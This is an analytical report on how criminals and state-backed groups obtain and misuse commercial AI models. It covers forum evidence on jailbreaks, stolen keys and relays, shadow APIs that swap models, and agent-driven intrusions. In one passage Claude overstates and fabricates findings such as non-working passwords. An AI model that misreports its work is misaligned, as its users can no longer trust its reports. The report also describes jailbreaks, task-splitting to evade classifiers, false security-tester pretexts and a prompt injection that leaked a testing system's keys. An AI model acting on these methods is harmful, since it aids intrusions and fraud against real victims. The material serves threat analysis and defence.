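Hughes and colleagues also summarise a smaller study of 160 forum threads, published by Dupont, Whelan and Paquette in February 2026, which reached similar conclusions. Forum users mostly tried to jailbreak or adapt mainstream products, and very few succeeded with custom-made criminal ones.

The people who benefited from AI could usually program already. They used ordinary chatbots to fix errors or write routine code, often for legitimate jobs or hobbies. Attempts at malware were received less well. When one user posted a method for disguising malware with DeepSeek's help, another replied that such work would make a security analyst's job very easy. For most criminal tasks, people kept using ready-made scripts.

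AI caught on much more in trades that already depended on volume. Forum users described filling websites with machine-written articles to collect advertising money, running social media bots, and using cloned voices in romance-scam conversations. Many of these schemes earned no more than a few hundred dollars a week and still took a lot of manual work.

### Do safeguards hold beginners back?

Hughes and colleagues conclude that the safeguards on commercial models add enough cost and trouble to keep beginners from using them for crime on a large scale. They admit this is a surprising result for a paper so critical of the AI industry. Their main evidence is how quickly jailbreaks stopped working after late 2024.

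Hughes and colleagues cite a forum user who was selling fake nude images of real women for a dollar each in 2023. Customers would have had little reason to pay if mainstream image generators had made such pictures on request, so the price is a rough measure of how much the safeguards were worth. The researchers suggest tracking such prices over time. They contrast these services with Grok's image generator, which in early 2026 let untrained users make sexualised images of real people, leading to calls for a ban on the whole platform.

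The case is weaker for hacking. If refusals were the main obstacle for beginners, products that never refused should have helped them, but Dark AI apparently didn't. Beginners also struggled with ordinary coding, which mainstream models readily help with. Much of their difficulty seems to have come from not knowing what to ask for or how to spot a mistake. Safeguards may still have made things worse by forcing them to choose between a strong model that might refuse and a weak one that wouldn't. Forum posts can't show how much each problem mattered. Measuring that would require observing beginners using a strong model with no safeguards.

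Safeguards are less effective against people who can split a job into innocent-looking pieces. HONESTCUE, malware that Google found in September 2025, requests short programs from Gemini and uses them to download and run more malware. Each request looks harmless on its own, and Google thinks its system would be unlikely to flag it as malicious. The technique probably doesn't require an expert. Google Threat Intelligence Group suspects that HONESTCUE's author is one person or a small group with modest technical skill, and that the project is still experimental.

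### Successful users may not post

A criminal who has found a profitable use for AI has good reason to keep quiet about it. One forum user wrote in 2023 that the few people who succeed at online money-making schemes avoid drawing attention to themselves.

Hughes and colleagues reply that a hacker who could prove that AI worked would gain status on the forums, and that sellers would use the proof to market their products. They add that new criminal methods usually create a trade in tools, guides and support, but they found hardly any of that for AI hacking. They also found that the forums were full of practical advice in the areas where AI had clearly changed things, such as spam websites.

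The last reply is the most convincing, because it compares two uses of AI within the same data. But the two uses may not be equally easy to share. The researchers note elsewhere that sellers tend to give methods away only after those methods become less effective, so a good hacking technique might take months or years to reach an open forum.

A fall in the number of threads is also poor evidence by itself, since people may stop discussing a method because it works or because it disappoints them. Threads about automatic article writing peaked early and then declined steadily, and Hughes and colleagues think this may be because the methods worked and people no longer needed to discuss them. They interpret the decline in Dark AI threads as a sign of disappointment. They have grounds for reading the two declines differently, because the early article-writing threads contain reports of success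 and the Dark AI threads don't.

A more serious limitation is that the study covers only open forums, which seems to be why it missed at least one kind of AI crime. Companies and police report criminals using faked voices and video in business fraud, but the forums contain almost nothing about it beyond news stories. Hughes and colleagues think more professional groups are responsible. They also accept that some of the underground may have moved to Discord, Telegram and YouTube, though they expect any major advance there to reach the forums eventually. The study is therefore good evidence about beginners and small-time fraudsters, but weak evidence about capable attackers.

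### What security companies have to gain

Most other evidence about criminal AI comes from companies that sell protection against it. Hughes and colleagues argue that these companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major threat, and that outsiders usually can't check the data. They say the same pressures helped spread the idea of Dark AI through company marketing and press coverage.

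Unit 42's article on WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT calls the two tools "a new baseline for digital risk" and warns that novices can now mount attacks that used to require knowledgeable hackers. It also advertises Unit 42's own AI security assessment. The article's evidence is some rudimentary scripts, a few phishing and ransom messages, and two Telegram channels with about 750 members between them. The tests show that the products worked when Unit 42 tried them, but not that any customer used one to break into anything.

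People without a commercial interest exaggerate too. Lin and colleagues, who are academics, wrote that services like WormGPT were "elevating the threat landscape to unprecedented levels". Some companies don't overstate the danger. Google's analysts reported in February 2026 that criminals had made no breakthroughs in developing AI tools. Ciancaglini and Sancho doubt that malware that gets code from a chatbot will ever become common.

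Rapid7, which also sells security services, accepts that the market is unstable and overhyped. But it disagrees with the forum study by saying that the demand is real and that AI lets less skilled people do more. They may disagree partly because they have different kinds of crime in mind. Rapid7 gives most weight to fraud, translation, forged documents and sorting stolen data, and says that most FraudGPT buyers use it to run scams rather than write complex malware. Hughes and colleagues also found AI spreading in fraud. The main disagreement is about whether AI helps beginners. Rapid7's evidence that it does is mostly sales pages and its analysts' judgement, while Hughes and colleagues have complaints from beginners themselves.

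### What changed in 2026

The first version of the forum study, from March 2026, used data that ended before the newest coding assistants became popular. In August the researchers extended the data to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads, and read another 575 of them closely.

The researchers found that forum users had taken up Claude in large numbers from January, at about the same time as ordinary software companies. Many used it for vibe coding, which means describing a program in plain language and letting the model write it. They mostly wanted ordinary software for running an illegal business, and seldom asked for anything specific to hacking. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get useful results. More skilled users could finish projects faster, but so could their competitors, and many announced new products that nobody would buy.

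Users were still looking for jailbreaks, which had become more elaborate. One from the spring of 2026 required extra software and models from two companies. Hughes and colleagues take this as a sign that the providers' efforts were working. It also suggests that some people were still jailbreaking the models, and forum posts don't show how many had stopped asking because they already had a method.

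The extension addresses the complaint that the study was out of date, at least up to July. But the forums are still no more representative of organised groups or states, some of which were using AI for much more serious operations in the same months.

By this time, forum users mostly wanted the same products as everyone else. They ran into usage limits and looked for cheap premium accounts, and a growing number of scammers sold them Claude subscriptions that didn't exist. Rapid7 found that criminals at the cheap end of the market usually skip specialist chatbots and use free tools or stolen access to legitimate services.

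## How do attackers gain access to commercial models?

An attacker who wants to use a commercial model without giving their own name can take over a real customer's access or open accounts under false identities. Some attackers do this themselves, while others can buy access from a large grey market. Most of that market's customers seem to be ordinary people who want a discount or live in countries where the providers don't sell.

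A thief may sell a stolen key to a broker, who resells it to a relay service. The service adds the key to a pool and uses it until the allowance runs out or the owner cancels it. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* reports that in China, where this market is largest, almost nobody handles every step. Most people specialise in one or two, so when a provider shuts down a relay, its suppliers and customers can quickly find another.

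### How thieves get keys and sessions

According to Anthropic, resellers get most of their compromised access from customers' mistakes. Developers leave API keys in public code, in websites and chatbots, and in phone apps that anyone can download and take apart. One French-speaking affiliate of the extortion collective ShinyHunters used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps, scan them for passwords and keys of all kinds, and send the working credentials to a Telegram group.

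Other thieves take keys while breaking into a company. Software that connects a business to several AI models is an especially good target because it holds keys for all of them. In March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed to have compromised LiteLLM, a widely used program of this kind. Google Threat Intelligence Group warned that the attack could expose many AI keys but gave no estimate.

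Some attackers look for AI systems that their owners have left open to the internet. For *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) set up decoy systems and recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes how the attackers divided the work: one operation scanned for open systems, another tested them, and a marketplace resold access to more than 30 AI providers. The session count indicates how actively attackers search for open systems, but it doesn't measure how many real systems they took over.

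Attackers also use malware to steal session tokens, the codes that keep a browser logged in to a website. With a stolen token, they can often use the account without a password or a second login check. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* examined data that malware had stolen from 5,871 computers and that a seller had released free on Telegram in August 2026 to attract subscribers. The data included 561 Anthropic session tokens from 404 computers, and 164 of them had not expired. It also included 24 working API keys for Gemini, OpenAI and two services that run other developers' models.

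Okta, which sells login security, concludes that most of the infected computers held AI-related tokens, but this is true only if the count includes Google's general login tokens, which give access to all of a person's Google services. About 7% of the computers held Anthropic tokens. Even an unexpired token may be useless if the victim's employer has noticed the theft and logged everyone out. Still, the data from these computers was a small free sample from a much larger trade in such data.

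### What stolen access is worth

Besides its resale value, stolen access offers the free computing and cover that Anthropic lists, but heavy use weakens that cover because it shows up on the owner's bill. Okta cites a software architect who received an unexpected $25,000 bill, a testing organisation that lost $600,000 of AI credits, and another organisation that lost nearly $1 million. In the cost model, stolen access brings the usage cost (u) close to zero, but the chance of being cut off (p) rises with use.

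The French-speaking political hacker described earlier, whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50029, eased this conflict by writing a program that searched publicly shared software for exposed keys and spread requests across the ones that worked. This mixed the hacker's requests with those of the keys' owners. During a month-long campaign in spring 2026, the hacker used Claude against 42 European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their suppliers, and broke into at least 14 of them. The hacker also built a search engine for looking up people linked to one political movement by name, and filled it with tens of millions of stolen records.

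The ShinyHunters affiliates, whom Anthropic groups together as GTG-50014, stole AI keys from the companies they broke into. They used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain, while the company they had stolen it from paid for the usage. Stolen access also seems to have been enough for fast, large-scale attacks. After breaking into a software company, one affiliate took data belonging to roughly 200 of the company's customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

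GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who had attacked hotel booking and financial technology companies, made AI companies the main target. The criminal hid instructions in material that one AI company's automated testing system would read, and the system exposed its keys for several providers' models. The criminal immediately switched to those keys and kept attacking. A second campaign used similar methods against about thirty AI companies in four days. The stated goal was to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and Anthropic says more than a dozen approaches all failed.

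GTG-50020's failure suggests that a provider can keep an unreleased model away from a determined thief, though this is only one case and Anthropic is describing its own security. Released models are harder to protect. In all of these cases, the thieves took keys from Anthropic's customers without breaking into Anthropic itself, so a provider can lose control of who uses its models even if its servers are secure.

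The month and the three weeks are probably not typical lifetimes for a stolen key, because Anthropic chose its most notable cases and can't report on thieves it never noticed. Kirk (2026) points out in *Inside the underground market for AI access* that attackers are also harder to trace when they use someone else's account.

### Accounts opened in bulk

Attackers who open their own accounts in bulk avoid the risk that an account's owner will notice the misuse. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that UNC6201, a group it links to China, had tried to use a public program that registers premium AI accounts and immediately cancels them. The program is supposed to handle the whole process, including phone verification and CAPTCHAs. A group with a steady supply of new accounts loses little when a provider bans one.

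UNC5673, another group that Google links to China, has mainly targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia. It used public relay software to pool Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Pooling lets a group share the cost of its accounts and keep working when it loses one. Google does not say how many accounts either group had or what they asked the models to do. Its findings are good evidence that these groups wanted access that would survive bans, but not of how much access they got.

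Free trials attract the same kind of automated registration. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* describes an AI video company that received over 105,000 suspicious sign-up attempts from 251 internet addresses. The original study gives a period of three years, or about 90 attempts a day, while Kirk's account, also from Okta, gives one month, or about 3,500 a day.

People can also use commercial models without buying or stealing anything, because many companies offer a free version through a website or app. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies projects that turn these free products into an API that other software can use. The researchers searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and found 5,032 candidates. An AI coding agent traced how each plausible project handled a request, and the researchers checked by hand every project that seemed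 to qualify. This left 513 projects that drew on 64 AI services.

The researchers also checked 100 of the projects they had rejected and found two that belonged in the study. At that rate they would have missed about 90 in total, although a sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate.

Of the 513 projects, 477 first appeared in 2026. DeepSeek's website was the most common source of free access, with 105 projects, followed by Gemini's with 86. Hou and colleagues traced 1,588 paths from a project to an AI service. On 83% of them, the project copied the messages sent by the service's own website or app. On 19%, it could choose or switch between accounts, which matters because free allowances are small. One coding service, for example, gives each free user 50 credits a month. The researchers found terms for 62 of the services, and 58 of those explicitly banned at least one of the practices involved.

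The study shows that free access is easy to repackage, but its figures describe the software rather than its users, so they do not show that attackers have used any of these projects. Half the projects had no more than one star, GitHub's equivalent of a "like", while the ten most popular had 89% of all the stars.

### How relay services make access cheap

Relay services sell access far below the official price. The table gives advertised prices from 2026, including one that SOCRadar's *Dark Token Economy* found on a seller's GitHub page.

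| Seller | Advertised price | Approximate share of the official price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical Chinese relay services | 1 yuan for $1 of usage | 14% | Qian |
| Poison Claude | Varies by model | 5–15% | Okta |
| Grey-market sellers of subscriptions | 70–90% off | 10–30% | Okta |
| A small relay on GitHub | 0.2 yuan for $1 of usage | 3% | SOCRadar |

A buyer can't tell from these prices whether access is stolen, and often has no other way to tell. Gizmodo's *There's a New Black Market Just for Stolen ChatGPT and Claude Logins* reports that Telegram sellers openly offer discounted access to Claude and ChatGPT through stolen sessions. Relays get much of their supply in less blatant ways. Qian lists free credits for new accounts, other people's unused allowances, student and corporate discounts, and $200 subscriptions split between several users. Some relays also use accounts bought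 with stolen credit cards, but Qian could not establish how many.

Poison Claude says on its website that it pools Amazon cloud accounts that come with $100 of free credit and sends each customer's request through one of them. Its operators accidentally left user numbers visible, and Okta counted 881 users. A similar service, which said it relied on credits meant for start-ups, had fewer than 1,000. Okta believes the Chinese-language market is much larger.

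Discounts this deep can make up for frequent interruptions. The HAWK project, the cryptographic attack described earlier, used about $100,000 of API access. At a tenth of the official price it would cost $10,000, and an attacker who lost everything and had to restart once would still pay only $20,000. But a low price doesn't guarantee enough supply. A relay built on accounts with $100 credits each would use up 1,000 of them on that one project. A single key stolen from a large company might supply the same amount, but only until the company noticed the charges.

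The advertised price can also be misleading. Providers charge much less for text a model has recently processed, such as the earlier part of a long conversation. Qian notes that a relay often loses this discount when it moves a customer between accounts. The customer then pays for more usage, and some relays may inflate the amount on purpose.

### Does the buyer get the advertised model?

A relay's customer can't see which model is answering. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) investigated what it calls shadow APIs, services that resell commercial models in restricted regions without disclosing where the access comes from. The researchers looked through the code that academics publish with their papers and found 17 of these services, which 187 papers had used.

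Zhang and colleagues chose three of the services and tested eight models on each between September and December 2025. They used a technique called fingerprinting, which compares a model's answers to a fixed set of questions with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 tests, the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. For example, two services sold access to GPT-5, but the answers looked like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. The technique was right 96% of the time on models whose identity the researchers already knew, so its errors are unlikely to explain more than one or two of the 11 mismatches.

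Even a relay that seemed to provide the right model could give poor results. All three services passed the fingerprint test for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model scored only about 37% on medical exam questions through them, compared with 84% through Google's API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the sellers saved money by limiting how much the model reasoned before it answered. Expensive services were no more reliable than cheap ones in this sample, though 24 tests are too few to rule out a difference.

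Zhang and colleagues tested only three services, and they counted the models on offer that failed, not individual calls. SOCRadar exaggerates these results when it says that relays swap the model in nearly half of all calls across the 17 services.

Model swapping is a problem for attackers because they usually choose a commercial model for its ability. A refusal is obvious, but an attacker who unknowingly gets a weaker model may waste days on code that doesn't work. Relays can also make jailbreaks less effective. When the researchers used one known jailbreak on Gemini 2.5 Flash, responses from Google's own API scored 0.90 for harmfulness, while those from the three relays scored about 0.67.

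### Attackers among ordinary customers

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and many people who use relays there just want a good coding assistant. Qian describes professors, students, technology workers and hobbyists who pay through Chinese payment apps and don't need a foreign bank card. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, says that buyers want low prices, a way round regional restrictions and, in some cases, model outputs for distillation.

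UNC5673 used the same sort of public software as these customers, so finding relay software on someone's computer is weak evidence that they are an attacker. None of these studies estimates what share of relay users are attackers, and a small share would be enough to cause serious harm.

Attackers can hide among a relay's ordinary users. The provider sees the relay's internet address and account, so it may not be able to tell whether ten requests came from one attacker or ten students. But unless the relay substitutes a different model, every request still reaches the provider's servers, where a classifier can screen it. Qian therefore overstates the case in arguing that the relay operator, rather than the provider, controls how customers use the model.

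The provider mainly loses the ability to link requests to a person and to one another. This makes little difference when a single request is plainly malicious, but a large one when an attacker splits a job into harmless-looking pieces, as the developers of the HONESTCUE malware did, and sends them through different accounts.

### What can go wrong for the attacker

Access through a relay can stop without warning. The owner of a stolen key may cancel it, a provider may ban the accounts in a pool, or the relay may close. Four of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues identified had shut down by the time they published. A large pool keeps the service running when a single account is lost, but the relay's operator can still disappear with customers' money.

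Resellers also cheat their customers. Anthropic found that GTG-50021, the Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group behind the fake Claude service mentioned earlier, sold its customers' stolen logins to other resellers. Okta found another seller who charged $40 for an account on the AI video service and falsely promised that it would become a paid membership when the free trial ended. BreachForums, a criminal forum, had already banned that seller for cheating people.

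The most serious risk for a capable attacker is that the relay's operator can read everything. An attacker's requests may name targets, include stolen files and show how an operation works. Several Chinese developers told Qian that relays make their real profit by selling these records, partly as training data for other models. Qian could not confirm how common this is. Some developers also warned of fraud and blackmail. In the cost model, this exposure greatly increases L, the loss when something goes wrong, because a spy agency that uses a relay to save a few thousand dollars could reveal an entire operation to a stranger.

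This may be why the attackers in these cases seem to have arranged their own access. GTG-50029, GTG-50020 and the ShinyHunters affiliates stole keys themselves, and UNC5673 used public software to pool accounts for itself. Anthropic says that attackers also buy stolen keys from brokers, but it doesn't name any of these groups as buyers. An attacker who runs a private relay doesn't have to trust a reseller, but can't hide among a reseller's other customers. The provider can still read the requests, and the attacker has to keep replacing keys or accounts that stop working.

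## Why do state-backed groups use commercial models too?

A spy agency has more reason than most criminals to want a private model, because a provider that reads its requests may learn whom the agency is spying on. Yet AI companies keep finding state-backed groups among their users. Price can't fully explain this, because almost any government could afford to run a downloaded open-weight model.

### What four groups did

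The table compares four groups that have used Claude or Gemini. Anthropic reported on the three with GTG names, and Google reported on APT45.

| Group | Targets | Work given to the model | Work kept by people | What the group built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, Chinese and state-sponsored | About 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical makers and government agencies | Scanning networks, finding and exploiting flaws, testing stolen passwords, sorting stolen data | Choosing targets; approving break-ins, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take | A framework that connects Claude to open-source hacking tools |
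| GTG-20006, linked to Russia | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe, including ministries, embassies and drone makers | Building and repairing malware, setting up phishing, running commands inside victims' networks, sorting stolen data | Choosing each target; adjusting the automated workflows | Windows malware, a phone-hacking kit, a phishing platform and a console for managing hijacked accounts |
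| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking, probably in Changsha | About 50 organisations, including companies and foreign governments | Looking for undiscovered flaws, writing and testing exploits, scouting networks, collecting documents | Developing the system, using its output and directing break-ins | Automated research workflows and a platform for collecting intelligence |
| APT45, North Korean | Unknown | Analysing known flaws and checking code that exploits them | Unknown | Unknown, though the volume of prompts suggests automation |

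GTG-1002 used Claude Code, a coding agent that can write and run commands. The group's framework broke each intrusion into small jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the operators claimed to work for security companies that were testing defences. After Claude found a flaw and showed it was exploitable, it wrote a report for a person to approve. In one example from Anthropic, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

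Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. Because the estimate is based on the pace and volume of requests, it measures effort rather than success. Investigators confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

GTG-20006 had more of its own tools. Anthropic says its evidence is consistent with public reports that link the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments consider part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. Spies normally use a piece of malware until security products detect it, and then have to develop a new version. GTG-20006 used AI agents to watch for detections and repeatedly alter the malware until nothing flagged it.

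The group used these tools in some elaborate operations. It broke into at least three companies that run hotel guest Wi-Fi and redirected guests to pages that offered malware. It also stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was made. Anthropic concludes that AI has, "at least in theory", shifted the burden of this contest onto defenders, but gives no figures for how often the rebuilt malware got past defenses.

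GTG-10007 is the weakest example of a state choosing a commercial model. Two of its operators were undergraduates, who couldn't pay to train a frontier model even if their government could. One of them was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. Anthropic calls the operation espionage and says the group collected documents that matched state intelligence priorities, but doesn't name a sponsor.

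They still ran an ambitious research programme. Their agents took apart the software inside network security devices, suggested possible flaws, wrote exploits and tested them on copies in a lab. In one month, one workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. Thirteen other agents gathered documents on a schedule, including public material from US military websites.

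Much less is known about APT45. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw the group send thousands of repetitive prompts about known flaws. Google says this gave APT45 a stock of exploits that would be impractical to manage without AI, but doesn't say whether the group used any of them.

### How much of the software is their own?

The three groups that used Claude rented the model and built only part of the software around it. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on free penetration-testing tools, and its own work went mainly into connecting them to Claude. It rented the coding agent along with the model. GTG-20006's tools were more original, but Claude did much of the maintenance.

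Some groups may not need to build a framework. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a suspected Chinese group that attacked a Japanese technology company with Hexstrike and Strix, two ready-made tools that let AI agents look for security flaws. Google doesn't say which model the tools used.

These groups assemble a system from free tools, a rented model and code the model helped write, and they keep most of it when a provider bans them. GTG-1002 connected its tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to other software, so it could probably have switched to another company's model with some extra work. In the earlier cost model, owning the surrounding software reduces L, the loss from being cut off.

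### What 832 banned accounts add

Four groups are too few to establish a pattern. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic, their employer, had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched it to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. They recorded 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

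They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which measures how worried a defender should be, not how likely an attack is to succeed. The score adds up how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm the activity did or could do. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any one of them makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues added them instead so they would notice someone who had built working malware but had no known victim.

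Most users wanted help preparing for attacks. About 69% used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware, while only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others inside a victim's network). Those 54 averaged a score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

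GTG-1002 scored 100, although it used only 30 techniques and several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues attribute its score to scaffolding, the code and tools that let a model carry out many steps by itself. This supports the idea that attackers gain most from the system they build around a rented model. But the argument depends heavily on GTG-1002, and the researchers didn't measure scaffolding in the other 831 accounts.

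The study's figures also combine spies, criminals and everyone else, so they are of little use for judging states in particular. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to classify, which may have favoured heavy users. They accept that better detection may explain some of the rise in risk. The score also gives the most weight to techniques such as lateral movement, so the high scores of those 54 accounts seem to result partly from the scoring method.

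About 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code. Most of these attackers probably wanted a finished product that could write, run and correct code, as well as the model inside it.

### What OpenAI has seen

OpenAI has found similar users on ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes accounts that used ChatGPT for phishing and scripts. Their activity overlapped with that of known hacking groups and matched the needs of Chinese intelligence. Someone had reportedly used the email address behind at least one of the accounts to send phishing messages. A companion case study, also titled *Cyber Operation* (2025), covers Korean-language users who worked on malware and the servers that control it. Their activity resembled a phishing campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions, but the resemblance does not confirm who they were.

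OpenAI's June 2026 report on propaganda, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. One seems to have belonged to a social media team at a private company that worked for provincial governments. Its members posed as Americans and used ChatGPT to write comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. The other group used the vocabulary of China's public security system and produced comments and cartoons attacking American tariffs.

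People did most of the planning in both operations. They chose the topics, ran the fake accounts and told ChatGPT how many comments to write. They also used it to edit work reports. Few real people responded to the posts.

OpenAI has an interest in this story, since one campaign attacked its industry and the other had links to accounts that attacked the company itself. But its evidence that the operators used ChatGPT is good because it comes from OpenAI's own records. The operators had to use VPNs, which hide a user's location, because OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China. Chinese models could surely have written these short comments, and OpenAI says it can't tell why the operators chose an American one.

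### Why rent when a state could own?

Better capability is a good explanation for the hacking cases. Open-weight models still lag behind the best commercial ones at hacking, so even a rich agency has a reason to use a commercial model. Anthropic linked one user to Chinese military research, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences. That user already had a model running on an internal network but still used Claude to design and write software.

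However, these groups weren't using the most capable models. Anthropic found malicious hacking only on Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, not on its more powerful Fable or Mythos models. The advantage over a good downloaded model may therefore have been modest, and some of it may have come from Claude Code. Capability also doesn't explain why anyone would bother to use a VPN to have ChatGPT write comments about electricity bills.

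Staff habits better explain why state-backed groups use commercial models. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that attackers mostly use AI as everyone else does, for research and troubleshooting. Google observed one suspected Chinese group asking Gemini about cloud systems the group didn't know well. A Chinese state security bureau wrote an internal manual on using AI that includes a prompt telling Claude to act as an intelligence analyst.

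The clearest example of dependence is in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), which describes North Koreans who fraudulently take remote jobs at technology companies to earn money for their government. They seemed unable to do basic programming or write professional messages without AI. About 61% of their activity was building the visible parts of websites and apps. They needed a convenient assistant for an ordinary office job, and a private model would have helped them little more than a commercial one.

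A contractor or junior officer working for a state may also simply use a commercial model they like, without anyone senior comparing it with a private one. OpenAI thinks a private company ran the data centre campaign, and Anthropic suspects that contractors ran two of the Chinese surveillance operations it found. Contractors have smaller budgets than states, so it may not matter that their client could afford to train a model.

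Renting a model also lets a group start as soon as it has an account, run many copies at once and stop paying when it finishes. At its busiest, GTG-1002 carried out several operations a second. To do the same with a private model, it would have needed enough chips for its busiest hour, and many would have sat idle the rest of the time. GTG-1002 and GTG-10007 both ran many agents in parallel, which is consistent with this explanation, but neither case shows that the group chose to rent for this reason.

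A shortage of chips could strengthen that motive, especially for North Korea, Russia and China, which all face export controls. But a shortage is a much bigger obstacle to training a frontier model than to running an existing open-weight one. None of these cases contains direct evidence that a lack of chips drove the group to a commercial provider.

Being able to hide in normal traffic explains even less. GTG-1002 disguised its requests as routine security work, but it wouldn't have needed to hide them from a provider if it had run a model privately. Hiding in normal traffic does help when malware contacts a model from inside a victim's network, because a connection to a popular AI service may look ordinary to the victim's security staff. But most of the work in these cases happened on the attackers' own computers.

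The last explanation is that getting caught has few consequences. Anthropic banned a platform that gave virologists at civilian and military institutions covert access to Claude, and its operator was back within days. As described earlier, some groups have prepared for bans by collecting spare accounts. Public exposure doesn't seem to deter them much either. The US Justice Department accused Chinese police officers in 2023 of harassing dissidents through fake accounts, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes very similar work by someone linked to Chinese law enforcement in late 2025.

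But a careless user can lose much more than an account. The Iranian state-sponsored group MuddyWater asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key. Google Threat Intelligence Group used this information to disrupt the group's campaign. Running a downloaded model locally would have kept the information from Google. An agency that understood this risk might still use a commercial model for routine coding, but it would have a strong reason to keep secrets out of its prompts.

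Overall, the cases best support a combination of capability, habit and low penalties. Capability matters most for difficult hacking, and habit for office work and propaganda. Because penalties are low, users doing either kind of work have little reason to give up a product they find useful.

### What providers can't see

Because providers' records miss anyone who runs a model privately, they are a poor guide to how common renting is. Suppose that a share r of state-backed groups rent models, and that providers catch a share d of those groups. Providers catch none of the groups that use only private models. Among the groups that providers catch, the share that rent is then:

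(r × d) ÷ [(r × d) + (1 − r) × 0] = 1

The answer is 100% whether r is 95% or 5%. The reports prove that some state-backed groups rent models and show in detail how those groups work, but they can't show that most states rent models.

Even when providers catch a group, they see only part of its work. Anthropic acknowledges that it could see only GTG-1002's use of Claude. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that attackers increasingly seem to use several models. One Russian propaganda operation, for example, used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for another company's video generator. If a group used a private model for its most sensitive work, a provider might see only the routine part and conclude that the group depended on its product.

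In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group found that criminals planning a mass attack had a zero-day exploit for a popular tool for managing computer systems. The exploit let anyone with a valid password get past the second login check. Google is highly confident that an AI model helped find the flaw and write the exploit. The code had textbook formatting, many explanatory notes and a severity rating that the model had apparently made up.

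Google doesn't believe the criminals used Gemini, but it hasn't identified the model they did use. It could have been another company's commercial model or an open-weight model running on the criminals' own computer. Google learned about the exploit by investigating the attackers, not by checking its own users' accounts. This kind of investigation can reveal work done on a private model, but only if someone finds the result and recognises it as AI-written. A more careful attacker could have removed the notes and the invented rating.

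In cases linked to states, too, it can be unclear which model the attackers used. Google Threat Intelligence Group linked attacks on Ukrainian organisations to Russia and found two kinds of malware in them, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM. Both contained AI-written filler that helped to hide their purpose. LONGSTREAM, for example, checked the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times for no useful reason. Google can tell that an AI model wrote this code but doesn't say which one, so the malware isn't evidence that its makers used a commercial model.

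Providers' records can also make a group's use of a commercial model look more deliberate than it was. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes how two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, secretly forwarded user requests to Claude and collected its answers to train their own models. One request, from a user probably affiliated with the Chinese military, contained surveillance footage of a person being tracked. That user had chosen a Chinese service and unknowingly sent the footage to an American company.

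### States that run models themselves

There is some direct evidence that state agencies use open-weight models, much of it from people who also used commercial models. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports on "cyber special operations" against dissidents and foreign critics. According to OpenAI, these reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run AI models, including the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen. The reports may be exaggerated, since they were probably meant for the user's superiors.

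In October 2025, the same user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister, but ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked for help with a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI found matching posts online that didn't seem to come from its models. The posts had very little effect, and the most popular picture on one site had 108 views. But the refusal hadn't stopped the campaign, and OpenAI learned this only because the user came back for help with the report.

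In June 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group found that APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, was using malware called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. The malware queried a Qwen model for commands to collect information about the victim's computer and copy documents. It was the first malware Google had seen query a language model in a live operation. Anyone can download this Qwen model, but APT28 reached it through Hugging Face's API, probably with stolen access codes. This case is harder to classify because the group chose an open-weight model but still depended on a host that could have cut it off.

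Two other cases suggest that some users split work between commercial and private models. The user linked to Chinese military research had Claude help build a program of about 16 modules for planning attacks on air defences. The program ranked radars and missile sites by value and worked out how to jam them. Partway through, the user changed the program's standard scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The user also connected the program to the model on the internal network. Anthropic doesn't identify that model, so it's unclear whether it was open-weight.

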